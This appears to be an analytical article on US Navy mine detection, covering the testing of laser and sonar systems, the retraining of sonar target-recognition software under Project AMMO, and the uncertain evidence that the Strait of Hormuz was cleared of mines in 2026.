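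In fiscal 2015, DOT&E found that the laser sensor had a high probability of detection and a low false alarm rate only in favourable conditions, though the supplier's product sheet, Areté's *Airborne Laser Mine Detection System* (2026), advertises both in shallow and deep water. The laser did not meet the Navy's requirement for detection and classification at some depths or on average, even after the Navy had reduced the maximum depth that counted. In some conditions it produced so many false classifications that the crew would have to wait for conditions to improve or make more passes.

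Missed mines are more dangerous if the commander does not know how many to expect. Suppose the planning software assumes that ALMDS finds 90% of mines, and the crew finds nine. The commander would estimate that there were ten mines and one remains. If the laser really finds 60%, there were probably about 15, and six remain. DOT&E warned that commanders would probably underestimate the danger to ships in this way. The Navy could compensate for the missed mines by sweeping the area afterwards, but it did not plan to include the necessary mechanical gear in the package.

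More passes also increase the chance of a breakdown, and each ship has only one helicopter for this work. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E calculated a 64% chance that the helicopter and its mine-hunting kit could complete three ALMDS flights of two and a half hours without a serious failure. For six flights over two days, the chance was 41%. If false classifications force the crew to fly twice as often, the ship is more likely than not to lose its helicopter for a time before the search is finished.

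### No verdict on the ship in 2026

In the 2015 test, the ship could deal with "only a fraction of the mines" in the Navy's scenarios, according to DOT&E. Much of the trouble came from the Remote Multi-Mission Vehicle, the semi-submersible craft that then towed the sonar. It returned with at least some of the expected data from only 15 of 24 launches. The Navy cancelled that programme in early 2016. It later moved the sonar to the present uncrewed boat and upgraded it to the AQS-20C, which has side-looking synthetic aperture sonars.

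The sonar now in service therefore may not share the AQS-20A's depth errors and false classifications. In August 2022, the Navy tested the new package from USS Cincinnati off southern California against realistic dummy mines. DOT&E judged the test sufficient to show that the crew could coordinate the package's basic functions. The next year, DOT&E asked the Navy to correct all the software failures seen in testing and to test the sonar again in realistic conditions. It also planned to assess the sonar's effectiveness in a classified report.

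ALMDS and AMNS never completed the same kind of test, but the Navy fielded both in fiscal 2016. The Pentagon's inspector general criticised how the Navy had managed the early parts of the package, and Navy leaders defended their decisions, according to *How Effective Is the LCS Mine Detection Package?* (2018).

In June 2025, the Secretary of the Navy certified that the littoral combat ship with this package, together with the Navy's other remaining mine-clearance units, could replace the older minehunting ships and helicopters in the Middle East. Nine months later, *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, a chapter in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), concluded that there was too little performance data on ALMDS and AMNS to determine whether the ship is effective with the package. The Navy had supplied some data from the fleet's use of both systems, but told DOT&E that it did not intend to carry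 out the missing evaluation.

This is weaker than DOT&E's 2015 conclusion that the package would not be effective in combat, and it does not show that ALMDS still misses too many mines. But the most recent public test results for the laser and the neutraliser are poor and about a decade old, and commanders still need a reliable detection rate to estimate how many mines remain after a search.

Several retired captains who had served on minesweepers told Military Times (*The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East*, 2026) that the new ships are less effective than the old ones. A few weeks after DOT&E's report, the Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, defended the equipment as "a very good package" (Navy Times, *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is a very good package*, 2026).

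More testing would help only if it included clutter, meaning harmless objects that resemble mines. In 2019, DOT&E assessed Knifefish, an underwater vehicle that the Navy then planned to add to the package. The test used a few types of mine that engineers had also used to develop the system. It produced no data on whether Knifefish could tell mines from clutter, so a vehicle that marked every object on the seabed as a mine could have scored well on detection. The Navy removed Knifefish from the package in fiscal 2024.

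### Missing recordings and murky water

Some newer evidence comes from a 2025 Navy briefing to international naval observers. *Demining Hormuz*, a 2026 article by Spendley and Johnston for Hunterbrook Media, describes the briefing and its slides, which the outlet had obtained. In the briefing, a Navy director responsible for mine countermeasures reported on the crews' final training before deployment. An investment firm affiliated with Hunterbrook Media may trade on its reporting, but the outlet stated that the firm had no positions related to this article when it was published. The Pentagon declined to comment.

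On several missions the sonar failed to record any data, and the crew found out only when they reviewed the mission. Any mines in those areas went undetected, but the crew then knew they had to search again. A partial failure could be more dangerous if nobody noticed the gap, because the crew might count the missing strip as searched.

The second problem was identification. American doctrine requires a camera to confirm a mine visually, and the AQS-20 has to pass directly over a bottom mine to photograph it. According to Spendley and Johnston, visual identification failed even in the fairly clear water off southern California, and they expect the murky, shallow Persian Gulf to be far worse. DOT&E reported that operators had already struggled to identify bottom objects in less clear water during a 2012 assessment of the AQS-20A.

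Murky water greatly reduces the light that reaches a camera from a mine. If each metre of water lets 75% of the light through, a camera 3 metres above a mine receives about 18% of the light it would get without any loss, because the light has to travel down and back. If each metre lets only 25% through, the share falls to about 0.02%, and light scattered by particles then easily hides the mine. Moving the camera to a metre above the mine would raise the share to about 6%, but errors in depth and position make it hard to tow a sonar that close without missing or hitting the mine.

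When the camera fails, the operator has no new evidence, so the contact stays mine-like under the Navy's 1996 manual and the crew would have to pass it to a diver or the helicopter. In murky water, false alarms that a quick look could have ruled out therefore become some of the most expensive to resolve.

The officer giving the briefing concluded that the US Navy should identify mines with very detailed sonar images, as other navies already do. Sound passes through murky water far better than light. But a sharper sonar image still mainly shows the shape and shadow that made the operator suspicious, while a camera could show that a boulder is covered in barnacles and has no metal case.

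### Review after the mission or during it

In MarineLink's *Navy Prepares Remote Minehunting System as Future Asset*, a Navy engineer said that operators of the earlier tow vehicle already saw its sonar images in real time on the ship's consoles and also recorded them for later analysis. But the vehicle had one kind of radio that carried a lot of data but only within line of sight, and another that reached over the horizon but carried only some of the sonar data.

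The amount of data explains the difference. A sonar that images a strip 200 metres wide at 3 metres a second, with pixels 5 centimetres across, produces 240,000 pixels a second, or about 1.9 megabits a second at one byte per pixel. A picture of a single contact, 5 metres on each side, takes only 0.08 megabits. A slow radio link just fast enough to send one such picture every second could send less than a twentieth of the full image. An operator who reviews a mission live over that link sees only what the software has marked.

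The operator's speed also limits how low the threshold can be set. At ten seconds per picture, one person can judge 360 marks an hour. In that time the sonar covers about 2.2 square kilometres, so live review works only if the software makes no more than about 167 marks per square kilometre. In the trial by the ATLAS ELEKTRONIK researchers, simple detectors produced 650 false alarms per square kilometre at 90% detection, even with the help of an earlier survey. An operator could review that many after a mission, but would need nearly four hours for each hour of searching. Review after the mission therefore allows a lower threshold if the navy has the time and enough rested operators.

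The main drawback of reviewing recordings after the mission is the delay before a second look. According to Spendley and Johnston, each mission with the uncrewed boat requires more than four hours of maintenance beforehand and an hour and a half of calibration after launch. The crew can review the last recording during the maintenance, but the same boat cannot return to a doubtful contact for at least five and a half hours. With live review, the boat could turn round within minutes and look from another direction while its estimate of the contact's position is still recent. The operator might also notice a failed sonar in time to repeat the search, though images on the screen do not prove that the equipment is recording them.

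Waiting several hours instead of ten minutes has one advantage, since a school of fish is more likely to have left. But the tide may also have moved a moored mine by then, and the software could mistake the mine for a fish.

Live review can also bring the ship closer to the mines. In 2015, the tow vehicle could search beyond the horizon, but it could identify bottom mines only within line of sight of the ship. The ship would have had to follow the vehicle down a long channel, and the crew would first have had to clear mines from each area where the ship would wait. DOT&E estimated that this would have nearly tripled the time to clear the test field. Spendley and Johnston write that the uncrewed boats' short radio range also forces the ship to work near or inside minefields.

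The British, Dutch and Belgian navies also buy SeeByte's software to help operators review recordings after a mission. The US Navy has wanted to move away from post-mission review since at least its budget request for fiscal 2015, which listed among its aims automatic target recognition, reducing or eliminating post-mission analysis time, and going from detection to attack in a single pass.

A crew could combine the two kinds of review. During the mission, the software could use a strict threshold and send back only the contacts it rated most mine-like, so that the boat could immediately take a second look. After the boat returned, the operator could search the full recording with a lower threshold to look for mines with weak echoes, having already dealt with some of the clearest contacts.

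## Retraining detectors for new mines: Project AMMO and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

A good threshold is of little use if the software gives real mines low scores, which can happen when the type of mine or seabed was missing from its training images. Since 2022 the US Navy has been trying to get retrained software onto its underwater vehicles faster. In 2026 it had to search the Strait of Hormuz for newly laid mines.

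### Why a detector fails somewhere new

*Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* measured how well detectors perform in an unfamiliar place. The study used about 500,000 small sonar images from three locations, training each neural network on two and testing it on the third. Every network sorted its training images almost perfectly. On the unseen location, average precision (a score out of 100 for ranking targets above clutter) ranged from 55 for a small network from an earlier study to 90 for the best large one.

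A network can learn to rely on coincidences in its training examples. If most of the mines lay on smooth sand and most of the rocks on gravel, it may treat smooth sand as evidence of a mine. More varied training helps. Pretraining one network on ordinary photographs, instead of training it from scratch, raised its score on the unseen locations from 20 to 79.

Even the best scores probably overstate performance in a real search. The test had about four clutter images for every target, far fewer than a real search would produce. For a second measure, the researchers picked the threshold that gave the best result on the test images. A navy arriving at a new strait cannot do this because it does not yet know which contacts are mines.

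An invented example shows how an unfamiliar seabed affects false alarms and how an unfamiliar mine affects missed detections. Suppose a detector flags any object that scores above 2. On the familiar seabed, clutter scores 0 on average and familiar mines score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The new seabed raises the average clutter score to 0.5, and the new mine scores only 2 on average.

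| Situation | Threshold | Mines marked | Clutter marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar seabed, familiar mine | 2 | 84% | 2% |
| New seabed, familiar mine | 2 | 84% | 7% |
| New seabed, new mine | 2 | 50% | 7% |
| New seabed, new mine | 1 | 84% | 31% |

The operator would notice the extra false alarms on the new seabed, but the screen would not show that the software was missing half the new mines. Lowering the threshold restores the detection rate but marks more than 13 times as much clutter as at home. Retraining is better if it can raise the new mine's scores.

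Changing the sonar can cause the same trouble. *Mine-JEPA* trained its classifier on side-scan images and left tests on synthetic aperture and forward-looking sonar for later. The mine's position also matters. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, describes moored and bottom mines as materially different detection problems.

### How Project AMMO updates the software

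Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) began in 2022 as a partnership between the Defense Innovation Unit and the Navy's Expeditionary Missions office. Verdict (2024) reports that the Navy was concerned that the machine-learning detectors on its vehicles were inaccurate and slow to adapt. Updates also had to wait for the vehicles' hardware maintenance, according to *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by Domino Data Lab, the San Francisco company that integrates the project's software.

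ExecutiveBiz reports that Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory build the detectors, while Domino, Arize AI, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases supply tools for training, tracking and monitoring them.

Navy slides by Captain Cameron Chen (2025) outline the retraining process for the MK 18, a family of torpedo-shaped underwater vehicles. When a vehicle records a new kind of object, engineers retrain the model in the cloud and shrink it to fit the vehicle's computer. They check its performance and record which earlier model and data it came from. The new model then goes to a forward base and on to the vehicles, where monitoring tools track its behavior.

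Somebody must first label the new images, and the slides do not explain who does so or how they check the labels. Having a diver or camera identify each object would make the labels more reliable but would take longer. Good examples of targets are also scarce. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) tried to get more out of existing images by retraining on the clutter that was hardest for a network to classify. This brought no improvement, which the paper attributes to the network having already learned those images. New recordings from the area of operations would avoid that problem.

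The Navy has run the whole process at least once, in an exercise in autumn 2023. Commander Eli Ford of the Expeditionary Missions office describes the exercise in Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*. The participants collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned the updated models to the operators. Ford gives no detection rates from before or after the update.

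Once a model is in service, engineers mostly have to monitor it without knowing the right answers. Fiddler AI describes a tool that compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images. If the embeddings from a mission differ from those of the training images, the tool reports "drift", and an engineer can use a map of the embeddings to find the images responsible.

Monitoring for drift should work well when the seabed changes, because the change affects thousands of images at once. A new type of mine might appear in only five images out of 100,000, too few to shift the overall pattern noticeably. Engineers could instead look for individual unusual images, but the seabed produces many of those, so that alarm would need its own threshold. Drift is also only a warning, since a detector may work well on a different kind of sand or miss a half-buried mine on the sand it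 was trained on.

The Navy may prefer to switch between models rather than retrain one each time. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, Haase, an official whose team works in the Expeditionary Missions office, calls tracking which models to use in which environments "an ongoing challenge". SeeByte has a method that might help. Guerneve and colleagues used software to group three-metre squares of seabed by texture, and a person then named each group after looking at typical squares. On six simulated seabeds, the software assigned squares to the right group with a precision of 85%. A vehicle could use a map of these groups to choose a model, though it would sometimes choose the wrong one.

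According to a 2024 Bloomberg report on gCaptain, the vehicles' models do most of the work of telling fish traps from explosives in the recordings, but sailors still review the images sent to them. Alex Campbell, who leads the Defense Innovation Unit's work with the Navy, said that the technology had halved the time it takes to search the seabed for mines, and that missions used ten fewer sailors and took two fewer days.

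Those savings are valuable, but they do not show that the Navy finds as many mines as before. If sailors see only the images that the software selects, the model's ability to detect local mines matters more than it did when they reviewed every image.

### The contract and the claim of six days

The companies' first contracts had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported the next award and noted that the project was expanding beyond mine countermeasures. Reuters' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) reported that in late April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, and presented it as a way to speed up the hunt for Iranian mines. Domino's blog post says the contract is meant to take the technology beyond mine countermeasures, so the full sum should not be counted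 as spending on mine detection. The Navy may also spend less than the maximum.

Domino claims that updates that used to take up to six months now take days. Its published figures have changed over time.

| Source | Retraining | Putting the model on vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 12 months | 6 months |
| Domino Data Lab (2024), June | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, August 2026 | 6 days | 6 days |

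Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at the Defense Innovation Unit, supported the company's claim, telling Bloomberg in 2024 that deployment had fallen from six months to less than a week, partly because the Navy could send a new model to a vehicle when it surfaced. Domino Data Lab's *Domino Secures APFIT Award for Advanced AI* (2025) gives the reduction in time as 97%, which fits a fall from six months to six days. Fiddler AI says this figure came from a live demonstration, which shows that the process can run that fast but doesn't establish how long it usually takes.

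Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". If retraining takes six days and deployment then takes another six, the total is 12 days, still far less than a year. That schedule depends on the Navy already having labelled sonar images of Iranian mines. If it must first obtain a mine or build a copy, lay it on a suitable seabed and record it from several directions, that work could take far longer than the software update. Simulated images would be quicker to produce but would have the weaknesses that SeeByte's researchers found in theirs.

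### What to test before release

A model retrained in six days must detect the new mine and still detect the old ones. Training on Iranian mines can change the weights that let a network recognise Russian ones. *Mine-JEPA* reports that further training on sonar images could make some strong networks worse at representing those images.

The test images should come from places that the training images do not cover. If engineers randomly split one mission's images between training and testing, images of the same rock taken seconds apart can end up in both sets, which inflates the test score if the model has memorized the rock. Engineers should also test the compressed model that will run on the vehicle, because compression can change its scores.

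A new model also needs a new threshold. Two versions can rank contacts in nearly the same order but use different ranges of scores, so keeping the old threshold of, say, 0.50 could make the detector flag far fewer contacts without anyone noticing. Operators would also have to learn the new model's typical errors. An operator who has learned over months that the old model often mistakes lobster traps for mines may not know which objects the new one gets wrong.

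Measuring false alarms is fairly quick, since almost any recording of ordinary seabed contains plenty of clutter. Measuring detection takes mines. Suppose a navy wants to be 95% confident that the model finds at least 90% of a new type. Even if the model finds every one, the test needs 29 independent examples, because

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047,

which means that a model that found only 90% would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. To show a rate of at least 95%, the test needs 59. Twenty-nine pictures of one dummy mine do not count as 29 examples, since they share the same shape, burial and seabed.

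Like retraining during a search, fast updating may reduce false alarms more than misses, because after a week in a new area engineers have thousands of rejected contacts and perhaps no confirmed mines. Before releasing an update, they should at least test the detector on stored images of every known mine type and on the new recordings with simulated mines inserted.

The Navy's AI strategy of July 2026 could make this worse. According to Domino, the strategy's main measure is how quickly forces turn data into an effect, and that measure improves if engineers skip a test. Public accounts of AMMO mention performance checks but do not give the detection rate or false alarm density that a model must reach before the Navy releases it.

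### The clearance of the Strait of Hormuz

Iran began laying mines along the strait's main commercial routes in early April 2026, according to *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Slayton, 2026). On 11 April, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that two destroyers had entered the strait to begin clearing it, with underwater drones to follow. CENTCOM then released little information for more than four months.

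The fullest public description is the Financial Times account retold by Stephen. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched with sonar, mostly at night, and a small team of divers could take an inflatable boat to a suspected mine and attach a charge. People therefore confirmed at least some contacts at very close range, which is good evidence of what those contacts were.

In late August President Trump announced that the Navy had removed or detonated every mine in the strait's international waters. A few days later Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, made the narrower claim that US forces had cleared the traffic separation scheme, the established pair of shipping lanes. gCaptain reported that the Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues warnings to merchant ships, still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes. The center also said that surveying and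 clearance were continuing throughout the strait.

Cooper did not say how many mines his forces had removed. The public record on detection is thin in other ways too.

| Question | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| How many mines did Iran lay? | About 80 in the key lanes, by the International Maritime Organization's June figure; Iran says only it knows where they are |
| How many mine-like objects did the searchers find? | More than 200, from unnamed officials |
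| How many were mines? | 11, from the same officials |
| How much seabed did they search? | The shipping lanes, with no area given |
| What share of the mines did they detect? | No figure |
| How many false alarms did software raise? | No figure |
| What part did ATR play? | No account |

The roughly 190 harmless objects are the closest figure to a false alarm count. But they were counted after someone had judged the sonar images, so the figure doesn't show how many marks an operator had already rejected. It also can't be converted to a false alarm density without the area searched. It is unclear from these accounts whether the vehicles in the strait carried models updated through Project AMMO. The Navy awarded Domino's new contract nearly two weeks after the clearance began, but the project was already running, so the vehicles could have carried its software.

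If Iran laid 80 mines in the lanes and all of them were still there, the search found only 14%. It seems more likely that the estimate was too high, since the only confirmed sighting in Stephen's account came from a Pakistani survey vessel in May. Some mines could also have drifted away or lie outside the lanes. The US has not published a measured detection rate, which would help to choose between these explanations.

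If US forces kept the recordings, the clearance produced valuable data for retraining. The data would cover up to 11 real mines and around 190 other objects that looked enough like mines to need inspection, so a detector trained on it could learn a lot about the strait's clutter but little about Iran's mines.

### Reviewing 2,800 hours of sonar data

A full search of the strait could produce 2,800 hours of sonar data, according to a wargame by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Bryan Clark of the institute presented the figures in April, and Dee (2026) reports them in *UDT 2026*. The scenario had two possible minefields, each 40 by 100 kilometres. The sonars scanned strips 600 metres wide, so covering one field took about 70 passes. The wargame counted 280 scans of about ten hours each, twice the 140 needed to cover both fields once, which suggests that the vehicles covered everything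 twice.

Clark's force had seven boats and 14 underwater vehicles with sonars. If each of these 21 craft completed one scan a day, they would finish in two weeks, which agrees with his conclusion that the clearance could take a few weeks if Iran did not seriously interfere. They would also bring back 210 hours of recordings every day. Watching all of it at the speed of recording would take about 26 eight-hour shifts a day, and the San Diego experiment gives some reason to worry about asking fewer people to work longer shifts.

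With ATR, the amount of review work depends on the density of false alarms. Each scan covers 60 square kilometres, so 280 scans cover 16,800 square kilometres, counting repeated coverage. At ten seconds per mark, the review times are as follows.

| False alarms per km² | Marks to review | Operator hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,800 | 47 |
| 10 | 168,000 | 467 |
| 60 | 1,008,000 | 2,800 |

Above about 60 false alarms per square kilometre, the operators would save time by ignoring the software and watching the recordings. Below that, a navy can choose how many false alarms to tolerate. Going from one to ten per square kilometre adds 420 hours of work, or about 53 shifts, which a navy might accept to avoid missing a mine in the world's most important oil route.

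The figures that Dee reports cover only the scanning. Review and inspection are harder to expand. Suppose the operators reject 99% of the 168,000 false marks, which would be a very good performance. That leaves 1,680 objects to inspect, or perhaps 840 if the second coverage marks the same rocks again. US forces dealt with a little over 200 mine-like objects in about four months, and at that pace 840 would take well over a year. The comparison is rough because danger and secrecy probably slowed the real operation, but "a few weeks" is believable only if very few false alarms remain after review.

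### Whether the lanes are clear

A search that finds nothing makes it less likely that a mine is present. How much less depends on the detection rate. If q is the chance that a lane held a mine before the search and p is the chance that the search would have found it, the chance that a mine is there after an empty search is

q(1 − p)/(1 − qp).

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 30% chance that a mine remains. After an empty search that would find 90% of mines, the chance falls to 4%. If the search would find only half of them, it falls to 18%. The sonar recordings would look equally empty in both cases, so a report of no more mines means little without a detection rate for the kind of mine and seabed involved.

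If a second search with an independent 90% chance of finding the mine also found nothing, the 4% chance would fall to 0.4%. But if the first search would have missed the mine because it lay deep in mud, repeating the search with the same equipment would leave the chance close to 4%. Searching with a different sensor or a newly retrained detector would add more evidence than another pass with the same equipment.

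Ship traffic provides another kind of evidence. *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that more than 4,000 commercial vessels had passed through the strait under US protection by late November. If a mine lay on their route and each passage had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting it off, the chance of 4,000 passages without an explosion would be about 2%. This is quite reassuring about the route the ships used, but less so about the water on either side, mines that are dormant or still counting ships before detonating, and mines that arrived recently.

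Iran has kept trying to lay more mines. On 30 August, two days after Cooper's announcement, US forces struck rocket launchers on Larak Island that they said were about to fire mines into the strait. On 29 November, a US aircraft destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat that CENTCOM said was attempting to lay mines. CENTCOM says the boat had not released any and the primary routes remain clear. Neither incident is evidence that new mines are in the water.

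Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in late November that two tankers had struck mines and caught fire. Maritime security authorities had not substantiated the claim when Schuler wrote. On 2 December Iran's navy said that another tanker had hit a mine in the eastern strait after entering a prohibited area with its navigation systems off, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine* (2026). Iran gains from such claims whether or not they are true, because they frighten shipowners away from routes it does not control. Missiles and drones also hit ships in the strait, so a fire aboard a tanker does not prove that it struck a mine.

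Confidence in a cleared lane therefore declines with time. If the chance of a new mine is 1% a week, a lane with a 4% chance of holding a mine at the end of August has about a 17% chance by early December. The only remedy is to search again. If the Navy stored its images from the summer, change detection could save the divers from returning to most of the 190 or so harmless objects they have already dealt with. That would let the operators use a lower threshold for new objects.
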